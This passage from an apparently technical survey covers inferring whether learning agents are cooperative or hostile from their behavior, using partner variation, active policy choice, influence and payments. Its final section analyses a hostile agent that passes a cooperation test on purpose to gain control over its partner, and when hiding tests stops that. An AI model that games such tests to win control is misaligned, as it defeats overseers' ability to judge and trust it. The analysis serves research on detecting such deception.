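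However, changing only the slope is not enough. If demand is P = 10 − sQ, a competitive industry with marginal cost 6 + Q/4 and a cartel with marginal cost 2 + Q/2 produce the same quantity for every s. In *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets*, Matsumura and Otani (2026) prove more generally that, apart from one special case, the data fail to identify conduct if and only if demand has the form P = Qᵅ r(X) + s(Q), where X stands for the variables that move demand. X then changes only the intercept (if α = 0) or only the slope. The result corrects a 1982 theorem by Lawrence Lau, which economists had long taken as the general version of Bresnahan's. Matsumura and Otani list recent applications of the approach, including a 2022 study of a homogeneous-goods market by Okazaki, Onishi and Wakamori and a 2025 evaluation of mergers by Aryal, Chattopadhyaya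 and Ciliberto.

Bresnahan's test identifies a number θ, which is 0 under perfect competition and 1 for a cartel. This number describes conduct, and several motives can lead to the same conduct. Suppose N equal firms choose quantities, and each gives weight w to every rival's profit. Their first-order conditions give θ = [1 + (N − 1)w]/N. Two selfish firms (w = 0) have θ = 1/2, and two firms that fully share each other's interests (w = 1) have θ = 1. If each wants to hurt the other as much as it wants to profit, w is −1 and θ is 0, so the price is the same as it would be if both firms took the market price as given.

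Conduct can also change while motives stay the same. *Competition and Collusion in the American Automobile Industry* (1987) found, under explicit assumptions about costs and demand, that a model of collusion fit the American car market in 1954 and 1956 and a model of competition fit it in 1955. The carmakers presumably wanted profits in all three years. Selfish firms can sustain a cartel if each expects the others to retaliate against price cuts, so a high θ is weak evidence that the firms care about each other.

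### Other environments and other discount factors

Changing the environment can remove the shaping ambiguity, which remains when only the partners change. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) studies several agents with the same reward, each acting alone in its own environment. It builds on Cao and colleagues, who showed that two environments can identify a reward up to a constant, but under a condition that is hard to check.

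For two such agents, the single-agent formula gives two expressions for one reward:

λ ln π₁(a | s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = λ ln π₂(a | s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)].

The policies, transitions and discount factors come from the data or from assumptions, so the only unknowns are the 2|S| values of V₁ and V₂, which satisfy one linear equation for each state and action. Adding a constant to the reward never changes behavior, so the coefficient matrix has rank at most 2|S| − 1. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the matrix has this rank. An observer who has only estimated the transitions should be careful, because small errors can change the matrix's rank.

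Two agents in the same environment can be enough if one is more patient than the other. Recall the agent at a start state that could go to a goal or wait, with a temperature of 0.1. At γ = 0.9, three different rewards made it go 65% of the time. At γ = 0.5, their predictions differ:

| Reward for going | Reward for waiting | Reward per step at the goal | Goes at γ = 0.9 | Goes at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
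| 1 | 0 | 0 | 65% | 99% |
| −0.043 | −0.104 | 0 | 65% | 65% |
| −3.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 65% | almost never |

The agent in the last row gets its −3.5 back in small amounts over time, which are worth too little to an impatient agent. Rolland and colleagues' condition for this kind of comparison is that the agent's choices of where to go next link all the states. This is the condition under which a single agent's behavior identifies a state-only reward.

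Some rewards remain hidden in every environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward cannot be identified, however many agents are observed, if the state includes an exogenous variable, one whose next value depends only on its current value. The weather is such a variable, so the bonus for sunny days cannot be identified. A partner that follows a fixed routine whatever the agent does is also exogenous, so changing the rest of the environment won't reveal whether the agent dislikes some part of the routine.

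In a game, the observer also has to track the partners. Rolland and colleagues assume that the reward for each state and action is the same in both environments, but an agent in a game responds to a partner-averaged reward, which changes if the partner adapts to the new environment. In the one-attempt crate game, all three rewards for robot 1 made lifting worth 0.81 when the partner lifted 90% of the time. If a change makes the partner lift only 50% of the time, lifting is worth 0.45 to a robot rewarded for deliveries, still 0.81 to one rewarded for every lift, and 4.05 to one rewarded for lifting alone. An observer who ignored the partner would treat all three averages as fixed and misread the robot's response.

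The partner's adaptation helps an observer who records it, because each new environment also supplies a new partner policy. If the partner does not adapt, a new environment can remove shaping from the averaged reward but cannot recover the separate rewards that were averaged. In the example with 10 states and 5 actions, determining the reward up to a constant requires at least seven combinations of environment and partner, because the ambiguity has 249 dimensions to remove and each combination removes at most 40.

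The reward also has to be written in a form that stays fixed when the environment changes. In the crate game, that means a reward per delivery rather than per joint lift, because the average reward for a lift changes with the success rate.

### A fixed reward and a familiar partner

All these comparisons assume that the agent knows how its new partner behaves. Suppose robot 1 in the door game meets the partner that goes left half the time, but the robot still expects it to go left 80% of the time. The robot's log-odds stay at 1.2 under either reward. The observer, who assumes the robot's beliefs are correct, solves the two equations and gets x = y = 1.2, which describes a robot that likes the left-hand door and doesn't care what its partner does.

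A wrong belief can even make a hostile robot look cooperative. If the hostile robot expects the new partner to go left 87.5% of the time, left and right are worth the same to it, so its log-odds are 0, the same as those of a cooperative robot that knows its partner. Observers should prefer recordings from after the agent has had time to adjust and check that its behavior with the new partner has stopped changing, although even stable behavior does not prove that its beliefs are correct.

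Some partners are so predictable that the agent hardly needs experience with them. If robot 1 knows that a fault lets its partner steer only left, it goes left 88% of the time if it is cooperative and 12% if it is hostile. *Comment* (Aguirregabiria, 2008) similarly uses extreme cases to avoid assuming equilibrium. Two firms decide in each of two periods whether to be active in a market. Each maximizes expected profit and knows that the other does too, but their beliefs about each other may be wrong.

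Aguirregabiria shows that the data still identify all the payoff parameters and the discount factors if some variable directly affects only one firm's profit and can take arbitrarily large positive and negative values. At extreme values, that firm's decision is almost certain, and a rival that knows the firm is rational must expect that decision. The result relies on a simple formula for profits and on the assumption that a competitor never raises a firm's profit. An observer who suspects hidden hostility or goodwill cannot assume the sign of a partner's effect, because that sign is what the observer is trying to determine.

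The agent's reward must also be the same with every partner. This assumption is doubtful when the reward includes an attitude towards the partner, since an agent can be loyal to one colleague and resent another. Suppose robot 1 has the team reward with the partner that goes left 80% of the time, and the exact negative of that reward with a partner that goes left 30% of the time. Its log-odds of going left are then 1.2 and 0.8. An observer who assumes a single reward gets x = 1.36 and y = 0.56, and wrongly infers that the robot likes the left-hand door, when it actually wants to cooperate with the first partner and thwart the second. Recordings with a third partner would probably contradict this inference, but they would not show which assumption had failed.

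### Agents that are still learning

Agents that are still adapting can be informative if the observer knows how they learn. *DIML* (An and Du, 2026) presents a method for recovering payoffs from such agents. An and Du mainly study payment rules that observers cannot inspect, such as a platform's rule for paying its workers, but the method applies to any fixed table of payoffs.

In their model, each agent keeps a score for each of its actions. After every round it sees what its partners did, works out what each of its own actions would have earned, and moves its scores a fraction α of the way towards those payoffs. It then chooses its next action by a soft best response to the scores, except when it occasionally explores at random. The observer looks for the payoffs that make the recorded sequence of actions most likely. DIML represents the payoffs with a neural network and adjusts the network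 by tracing its effect through every step of the agents' learning.

This kind of learning would separate the two rewards in the door game without a second partner. Let α = 0.1, and suppose robot 1's scores currently favor left by 1.2 under both rewards. After its partner's next move, this lead becomes 0.9 × 1.2 plus 0.1 times x or y.

| Robot 1 | Goes left after its partner went left | Goes left after its partner went right |
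|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 78% | 71% |
| Hostile | 71% | 92% |

Even if the partner goes left 80% of the time throughout, its most recent moves vary, and a learning agent responds to those moves instead of their long-run average. As α shrinks, the scores settle near the average and this source of information disappears.

An and Du prove identification for a simpler case, in which each agent gives a soft best response to the action its partners are taking at that moment. If the temperature is known, the observer can recover every payoff difference between the agent's own actions exactly. The payoffs are determined only up to a partner-only term, a constant that may depend on the partners' actions. Even an observer who watches the agent learn therefore cannot recover the attitudes in the one-off helper game. The proof does not directly cover agents that respond to accumulated scores. For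 those agents, the observer needs enough variation in the partners' recent actions.

Their experiments used simulated agents. In one, four agents, each with five actions, learned under payoffs from a random neural network. DIML recovered the payoff differences more accurately than a method that fitted a separate number for every joint action. In games about congestion and public goods, a method given the correct formula for the payoffs did better than DIML, with errors close to zero. DIML recovered payoff differences accurately in games with up to 300 agents, where each agent's payoff depended only on its own action and on how many agents chose each action. But it became less accurate as the games grew at predicting the agents' joint behavior after a change in how they learned.

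Recovery was much worse when An and Du gave the method incorrect learning parameters, such as the wrong temperature. Some of that error may affect only the scale of the recovered rewards, not the sign of a preference. Assuming the wrong learning rule is more serious, because a robot that copies its partner's last move would look cooperative in the door game even if it had no interest in getting the table through the door.

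An and Du add that the agents must explore enough to show how they respond to many combinations of their partners' actions, and that the payoffs must stay fixed while the agents learn. If the payoffs drift, the observer may mistake the drift for a change in what an agent has learned.

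## Interventions that separate the remaining rewards

Watching an agent play with partners who behave differently can separate rewards that are indistinguishable when it plays with only one partner, but an observer who waits for such partners may never get a useful comparison. An observer who joins the game can create one by choosing the policy the agent responds to, giving the agent new options, or paying it.

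### Choosing what the agent responds to

Bergerault and colleagues study repeated games between a leader and a follower. In each round the leader commits to a policy, and the follower sees it and plays a soft best response. The leader wants to learn the follower's reward well enough to plan, which they call strategic identifiability. The leader's loss is the return from the best policy against the real follower, minus the return from the policy that would be best if the inferred reward were correct.

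A leader that never varies its policy can fail this standard even with unlimited data. Suppose the leader and follower each have two actions, and the leader always plays each of its actions with probability one half. One possible follower gets 0.5 more for matching the leader's action, and another gets 0.5 more for mismatching it. Both are indifferent against an even mix, so both choose their actions with equal probability and produce the same distribution of data. Now suppose the leader earns 1 whenever the follower's first action is played. If the leader commits to its own first action and λ = 0.25, the matching follower picks its first action 88% of the time and the mismatching one 12%. Committing to the second action reverses these figures. The leader's better commitment therefore depends on which follower it faces, which cannot be determined from its data.

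Bergerault and colleagues construct such a pair of followers for every fixed policy the leader might use. The two followers' rewards are opposites, apart from a constant, and against the fixed policy a follower's choices don't change its average reward. If the leader instead plays its first action with certainty for a single round, the follower's response favors one of the two rewards by odds of about 7 to 1.

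Their algorithm chooses such policies systematically. It assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the joint action and that the leader knows the temperature.

1. In a warm-up phase, the leader plays a mix of actions that covers every combination of weights that the follower's choices could reveal.
2. It finds the weights that make the follower's recorded choices most likely.
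3. It works out which policy would make the follower's next choice most informative, and commits to that policy.
4. It records the choice, estimates the weights again and returns to step 3.
5. After K rounds of this, it plans with the final estimate.

Step 3 uses Fisher information. For a leader policy μ, this is the covariance of ψ_μ(b) divided by λ², where ψ_μ(b) is the features of follower action b averaged over the leader's actions. The covariance is taken over the follower choices that the current estimate predicts. With two follower actions, it is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability of the first action. Other things being equal, a 50/50 choice is therefore about 25 times as informative as one that the leader can predict with 99% confidence. The algorithm also favors policies that test what earlier rounds revealed least about.

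Bergerault and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the leader's loss is at most of order d/√K, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the temperature. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves this bound. They also prove that no method can improve on K^(−1/2) in the worst case. In their hard example, the leader has d actions, each of which tests one weight, and only one of the weights differs slightly from zero. The leader has to spread K rounds over d weights, so there is always some weight that it tests too little to notice. The average loss is then at least √(d/K)/44 times the leader's largest possible reward. The two bounds agree in K but not in d. (The paper also gives √(d/K) as an upper bound on the average loss, but its own theorem supports only d/√K.)

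The guarantee requires a warm-up whose length grows exponentially as the temperature falls, because a follower that rarely errs reveals little about the actions it avoids. In the experiments, however, a 50-round warm-up made little difference.

The main experiment simulates rangers and poachers in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, using a benchmark based on recorded elephant movements. The simulation divides the park into a five-by-five grid with 23 accessible cells. The rangers choose among 23 ten-step patrol schedules, and the poachers respond by choosing a cell. The three features are how much of the cell the patrol covers, how valuable the cell is to a poacher, and the product of the two. The true weights are 0, 1 and −2/3, so full coverage reduces a cell's value by two-thirds.

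The algorithm observed up to 1,600 poacher actions in each of 50 repetitions. It roughly matched or outperformed every alternative, including methods that learned from rangers who already played an equilibrium policy. Its advantage over those methods was clearest when the rangers reused the inferred reward for ten new objectives that prioritized the cells differently. This is evidence that actively choosing policies speeds up learning, but with unlimited data, passive observation would normally be enough in this experiment, because one fixed patrol policy already gives 22 equations for three weights.

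Active choice matters more when few of the leader's actions are informative. In a second experiment, only one of the leader's m actions affected the follower's reward. Always playing that action would earn the leader 0.88, while any other action earned a safe 0.75. A leader that knew nothing about the follower would expect only 0.5 from the informative action and avoid it. The algorithm quickly found that action and learned the follower's reward. Methods that chose policies at random learned much more slowly, and the gap widened as m grew.

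### Learning while playing

Bergerault and colleagues count only the loss from the final plan, not the leader's losses while it experiments. They also leave games with several states as an open problem. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach that covers Markov games. A learner plays alongside an expert whose reward it doesn't know, while trying to earn its own reward.

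The learner first plays its part of the current joint policy with the expert, and adjusts its estimate of the expert's reward to make the recorded play as likely as possible. It then adjusts the joint policy to raise its own return, and repeats both steps. The method allows any relation between the two agents' rewards, whereas earlier interactive methods assumed that they were identical or opposite.

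This freedom made a large difference in a simulated task where a robot and a person had to move around each other. The robot's return was −21.1, compared with −20.2 when both rewards were known and −54.2 for a method that assumed a shared reward. Across four environments, the new method's returns were within about 5% of those of methods given information it lacked.

Mao and colleagues also prove a rate of 1/√K, but unlike the rate for the leader and follower, it describes how fast the squared gradient of the learner's objective shrinks. Their K counts the algorithm's updates, each of which needs a new batch of play. A small gradient means that small adjustments no longer help the learner, but the inferred reward may still be wrong. A learner that only plays what currently looks best can also miss informative policies. In the matching example, a leader that had used an even mix and concluded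 that the follower was indifferent would have no reason to try anything else.

### Giving the agent influence over its partner

Neither approach can reveal a partner-only term. A poacher might resent or welcome the rangers' patrols, but if this feeling doesn't depend on where the poacher goes, it doesn't affect the poacher's choices. The rangers can plan without knowing about it, but an observer who wants to know the poacher's attitude needs a different experiment.

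The helper game, where the cooperative agent and the hostile one help equally often, has the same problem. Suppose the observer adds an earlier choice between supplying the partner with materials and withholding them. After "supply" the partner works with probability 0.9, and after "withhold" with probability 0.1. If the agent always helps afterwards, the two choices are worth:

| Agent's reward | Supply | Withhold | Difference |
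|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 | 6.4 |
| Hostile reward | 0.9 × (−8) + 0.1 × 0 = −7.2 | 0.1 × (−8) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.8 | −6.4 |

At a temperature of 1, the cooperative agent supplies 99.8% of the time and the hostile one 0.2%. One choice gives odds of about 600 to 1, whereas a million decisions to help gave no evidence. This result holds even if the agent sometimes idles, because helping is worth 2 whether or not the partner works, so idling loses the same amount after either choice.

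In general, write the partner-only term as g(b), and let ν_x be the partner's policy after the agent takes option x. The term adds Σ_b ν_x(b) g(b) to the value of x. If every option leads to the same partner policy, this sum is the same for all of them and cancels. If two options lead to different policies, the agent's choice between them reveals

Σ_b [ν_x(b) − ν_x′(b)] g(b).

To find g up to a constant, the observer needs |B| − 1 such comparisons that are linearly independent, where |B| is the number of partner actions, so one comparison is enough when the partner has two actions.

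The agent can also have influence by changing which states the pair reaches. If the partner drills only in the workshop, an agent that chooses where they work also affects how often it hears drilling. To separate a dislike of drilling from a dislike of the workshop, the observer would also need a workshop where the partner doesn't drill.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) states the principle for a single agent whose reward depends on the state. Each policy determines the discounted share of time the agent spends in each state. If some weighted sum of these shares is the same for every available policy, adding a reward with those weights changes all returns equally. The agent's choices therefore cannot reveal that reward, even if the observer adds other known rewards to the task. When the sum varies only slightly between policies, the paper's bound on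 the error is correspondingly large.

Weak influence has the same drawback in the helper game. If supplying raises the probability that the partner works by only one percentage point, a cooperative agent supplies 52% of the time and a hostile one 48%. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the correct type would then typically take about 1,400 choices.

### Known payments

Payments let the observer measure how strong a preference is. Suppose an agent prefers one action to another with log-odds of 1.2, and the log-odds rise to 1.7 when the observer pays it 1 for that action. Let D be the difference in expected return without the payment. Then

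D/λ = 1.2 and (D + 1)/λ = 1.7.

Subtracting gives 1/λ = 0.5, so λ = 2 and D = 2.4. The observer no longer has to assume a temperature. A second payment tests the choice rule, since paying 2 should raise the log-odds to 2.2.

Payments also let an observer compare how much two robots care about lifting when their temperatures may differ. Paying each robot 0.1 for lifting would raise its log-odds of lifting by 1 if λ = 0.1 and by 0.1 if λ = 1. The comparison assumes that both robots value the payment equally. If data imply λ = 2 and D = 2.4 for an agent that values each unit of payment at 1, the same data imply λ = 6 and D = 7.2 for an agent that values each unit at 3. The observer learns only that the preference is worth 2.4 units of payment.

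If the agent never errs, one payment shows only whether D is above or below a certain level, but a sequence of payments can narrow down its value. Amin and colleagues learn a person's general concerns, such as courtesy to other drivers, in this way from a series of tasks, each of which adds a known reward to the unknown one. The person starts in a random state and can either stay there or move to a reference state worth 0. Staying shows that the known and unknown rewards add up to at least 0, and leaving shows that they add up to at most 0. By changing the known reward, the observer halves the range of possible values with each task. If the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, ten tasks determine them to within 0.001. The number of tasks doesn't depend on the number of states, because each demonstration covers all of them.

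An observer who can't choose the tasks may never identify the reward but can still learn to predict the right policy. Amin and colleagues consider an observer who proposes a policy for each task and sees the right one only after a mistake, meaning a proposal whose loss exceeds a tolerance ε. Even if an adversary picks the tasks, their method makes at most on the order of n² log(n/ε) mistakes, where n is the number of unknown rewards.

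Binary search fails with agents that are still learning, because earlier payments continue to affect what they do. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) solves this for no-regret agents, whose average reward eventually comes close to that of the best single action in hindsight. The observer keeps adjusting the payments to minimize the agent's total reward, while the agent tries to raise it. The payments come to offset the agent's own preferences, so if an agent gets 1.2 more from going left than from going right, the average payment for going right ends up 1.2 higher than for going left. With several agents, the observer also sends them signals that separate their learning problems. The number of rounds needed is polynomial in the number of joint actions and grows as 1/ε² with the required precision ε.

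This method recovers each agent's reward only up to a partner-only term. That is enough to predict or steer equilibrium play, but not to learn whether an agent wishes its partner well, although the paper presents it as sufficient for most practical purposes. In the helper game, payments for helping would never distinguish the two rewards, but payments for supplying would measure the difference. The hostile agent becomes indifferent between supplying and withholding when it receives 6.4 for supplying, and the cooperative agent does when it receives 6.4 for withholding.

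Payments can also change behavior directly, and the observer may then need to know less about the reward. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, give the example of parents who want their child to come straight home from school instead of stopping at the park. The parents have a limited budget for treats and don't know how much the child likes the park. The method guesses a reward that fits the child's behavior so far and offers the incentive that would work best if the guess were right. If the child doesn't respond as predicted, the guess was wrong, and the response rules out many similar rewards. In simulations with up to 16 states, the best rule for choosing guesses needed fewer than seven rounds on average.

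Such a method has to learn the size of the rewards as well as their pattern. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, note that a five-dollar discount won't persuade someone to buy a car. Their search stops once the agent follows the desired policy, even if many rewards still fit. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy teaching through reward function learning*, gave conditions under which the number of rounds grows only logarithmically.

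### Side effects and costs

A new option may add a reward of its own. If supplying materials takes effort that reduces the agent's reward by 7, a cooperative agent's log-odds of supplying fall from 6.4 to −0.6. It then withholds more often than not, and an observer who ignored the effort would probably call it hostile.

A control condition can correct for this. The observer first gives the agent a version of the choice in which supplying takes the same effort but has no effect on the partner, and makes sure the agent knows this. The observer raises the payment for supplying until the agent supplies half the time, which happens at a payment of 7. The observer then keeps the payment at 7 and restores the effect on the partner. The cooperative agent again supplies 99.8% of the time and the hostile one 0.2%. The correction works if the effort feels the same in both versions and the agent has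 no other reason to care whether supplying works. For example, an agent that wanted credit for productive supplying would look cooperative.

A hostile agent may also do harm during a test. Each time it withholds, the team loses 6.4 on average. Weakening the test reduces the harm from each choice but can increase the total. With an influence of one percentage point, the team loses only 0.08 each time, but a hostile agent would withhold about 750 times in the 1,400 choices needed, for a total loss of about 60. A single strong test therefore does less harm here. A weak test makes more sense when one bad outcome would be intolerable, or when the agent makes many such choices anyway.

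The leader in a repeated game can include these costs in its plan. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) develop one method that chooses the leader's actions only to learn about the follower, and another that balances learning against the leader's own costs. For quadratic costs, they prove that the second method approaches the equilibrium in the long run. In simulations, exploration helped it get there faster. The theoretical results are asymptotic, so they don't quantify the leader's losses along the way.

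In the setting with no-regret agents, the minimum total payment required is proportional to the minimum number of rounds, so estimating rewards with high precision is expensive. An observer who needs only the sign of a preference can stop much earlier.

### When the agent cares about the result

All of these methods assume that the agent chooses as if it doesn't care what the observer concludes. An agent that does care may choose differently. For example, a worker who would accept a payment of 2 for a task might refuse it, hoping that the employer will offer 5.

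Zhang and Parkes recognize that a forward-looking agent may misrepresent its preferences. They argue that a simple rule can still teach it the desired policy if the agent is patient enough and the available incentives can produce that policy. This claim covers the agent's behavior but doesn't establish that the observer can learn its reward. The method for no-regret agents limits such misrepresentation by assumption, because an agent that kept giving up reward to influence later payments would build up too much regret to satisfy the assumption.

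In such cases, the observer is a player in a larger game. This is a signaling game, in which a player with private information acts first and a second player sees the action and responds. Here the agent knows whether it is cooperative or hostile, and the observer sees whether it supplies or withholds. The test works if the two types act differently (a separating equilibrium), but the observer learns nothing if they act the same way (a pooling equilibrium).

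Suppose an agent that supplies gets permanent control over its partner from the next step on. A hostile agent gains 8 per step by making a partner slack when it would otherwise work. With γ = 0.9, control is worth up to 8 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 72 to the hostile agent, far more than the 6.4 it gives up by supplying once. Both types therefore supply. If 5% of agents are hostile, 5% of those that supply are hostile too, and an observer willing to accept that risk will grant control to all of them.

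A more cautious observer learns something, but less than the original test seemed to offer. Suppose the observer grants control only if the probability of hostility is at most 1%. If every hostile agent passed, the observer would refuse control to all agents, and hostile agents would have no reason to pass. If none passed, the observer would trust every agent that did, which would make passing worthwhile for hostile agents. In equilibrium, about 19% of hostile agents pass, so an agent that passed has a 1% chance of being hostile, and the observer grants control after about 9% of passes. Passing is then worth 0.09 × 72 ≈ 6.4 to hostile agents, which makes them indifferent between passing and failing.

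By the same arithmetic, the types separate when a hostile agent would lose more by passing the test than it expects to gain. The observer can increase the loss by giving the agent more influence in the test, or reduce the gain by granting only a little control at a time. The observer can also hide the test among ordinary choices with the same immediate consequences. A hostile agent that makes one such choice will withhold if it thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its answer decides whether it gets control. Hiding the test works only if the agent can't recognize it and believes the chance is that low, and the observer must accept whatever harm hostile agents do in the ordinary choices.
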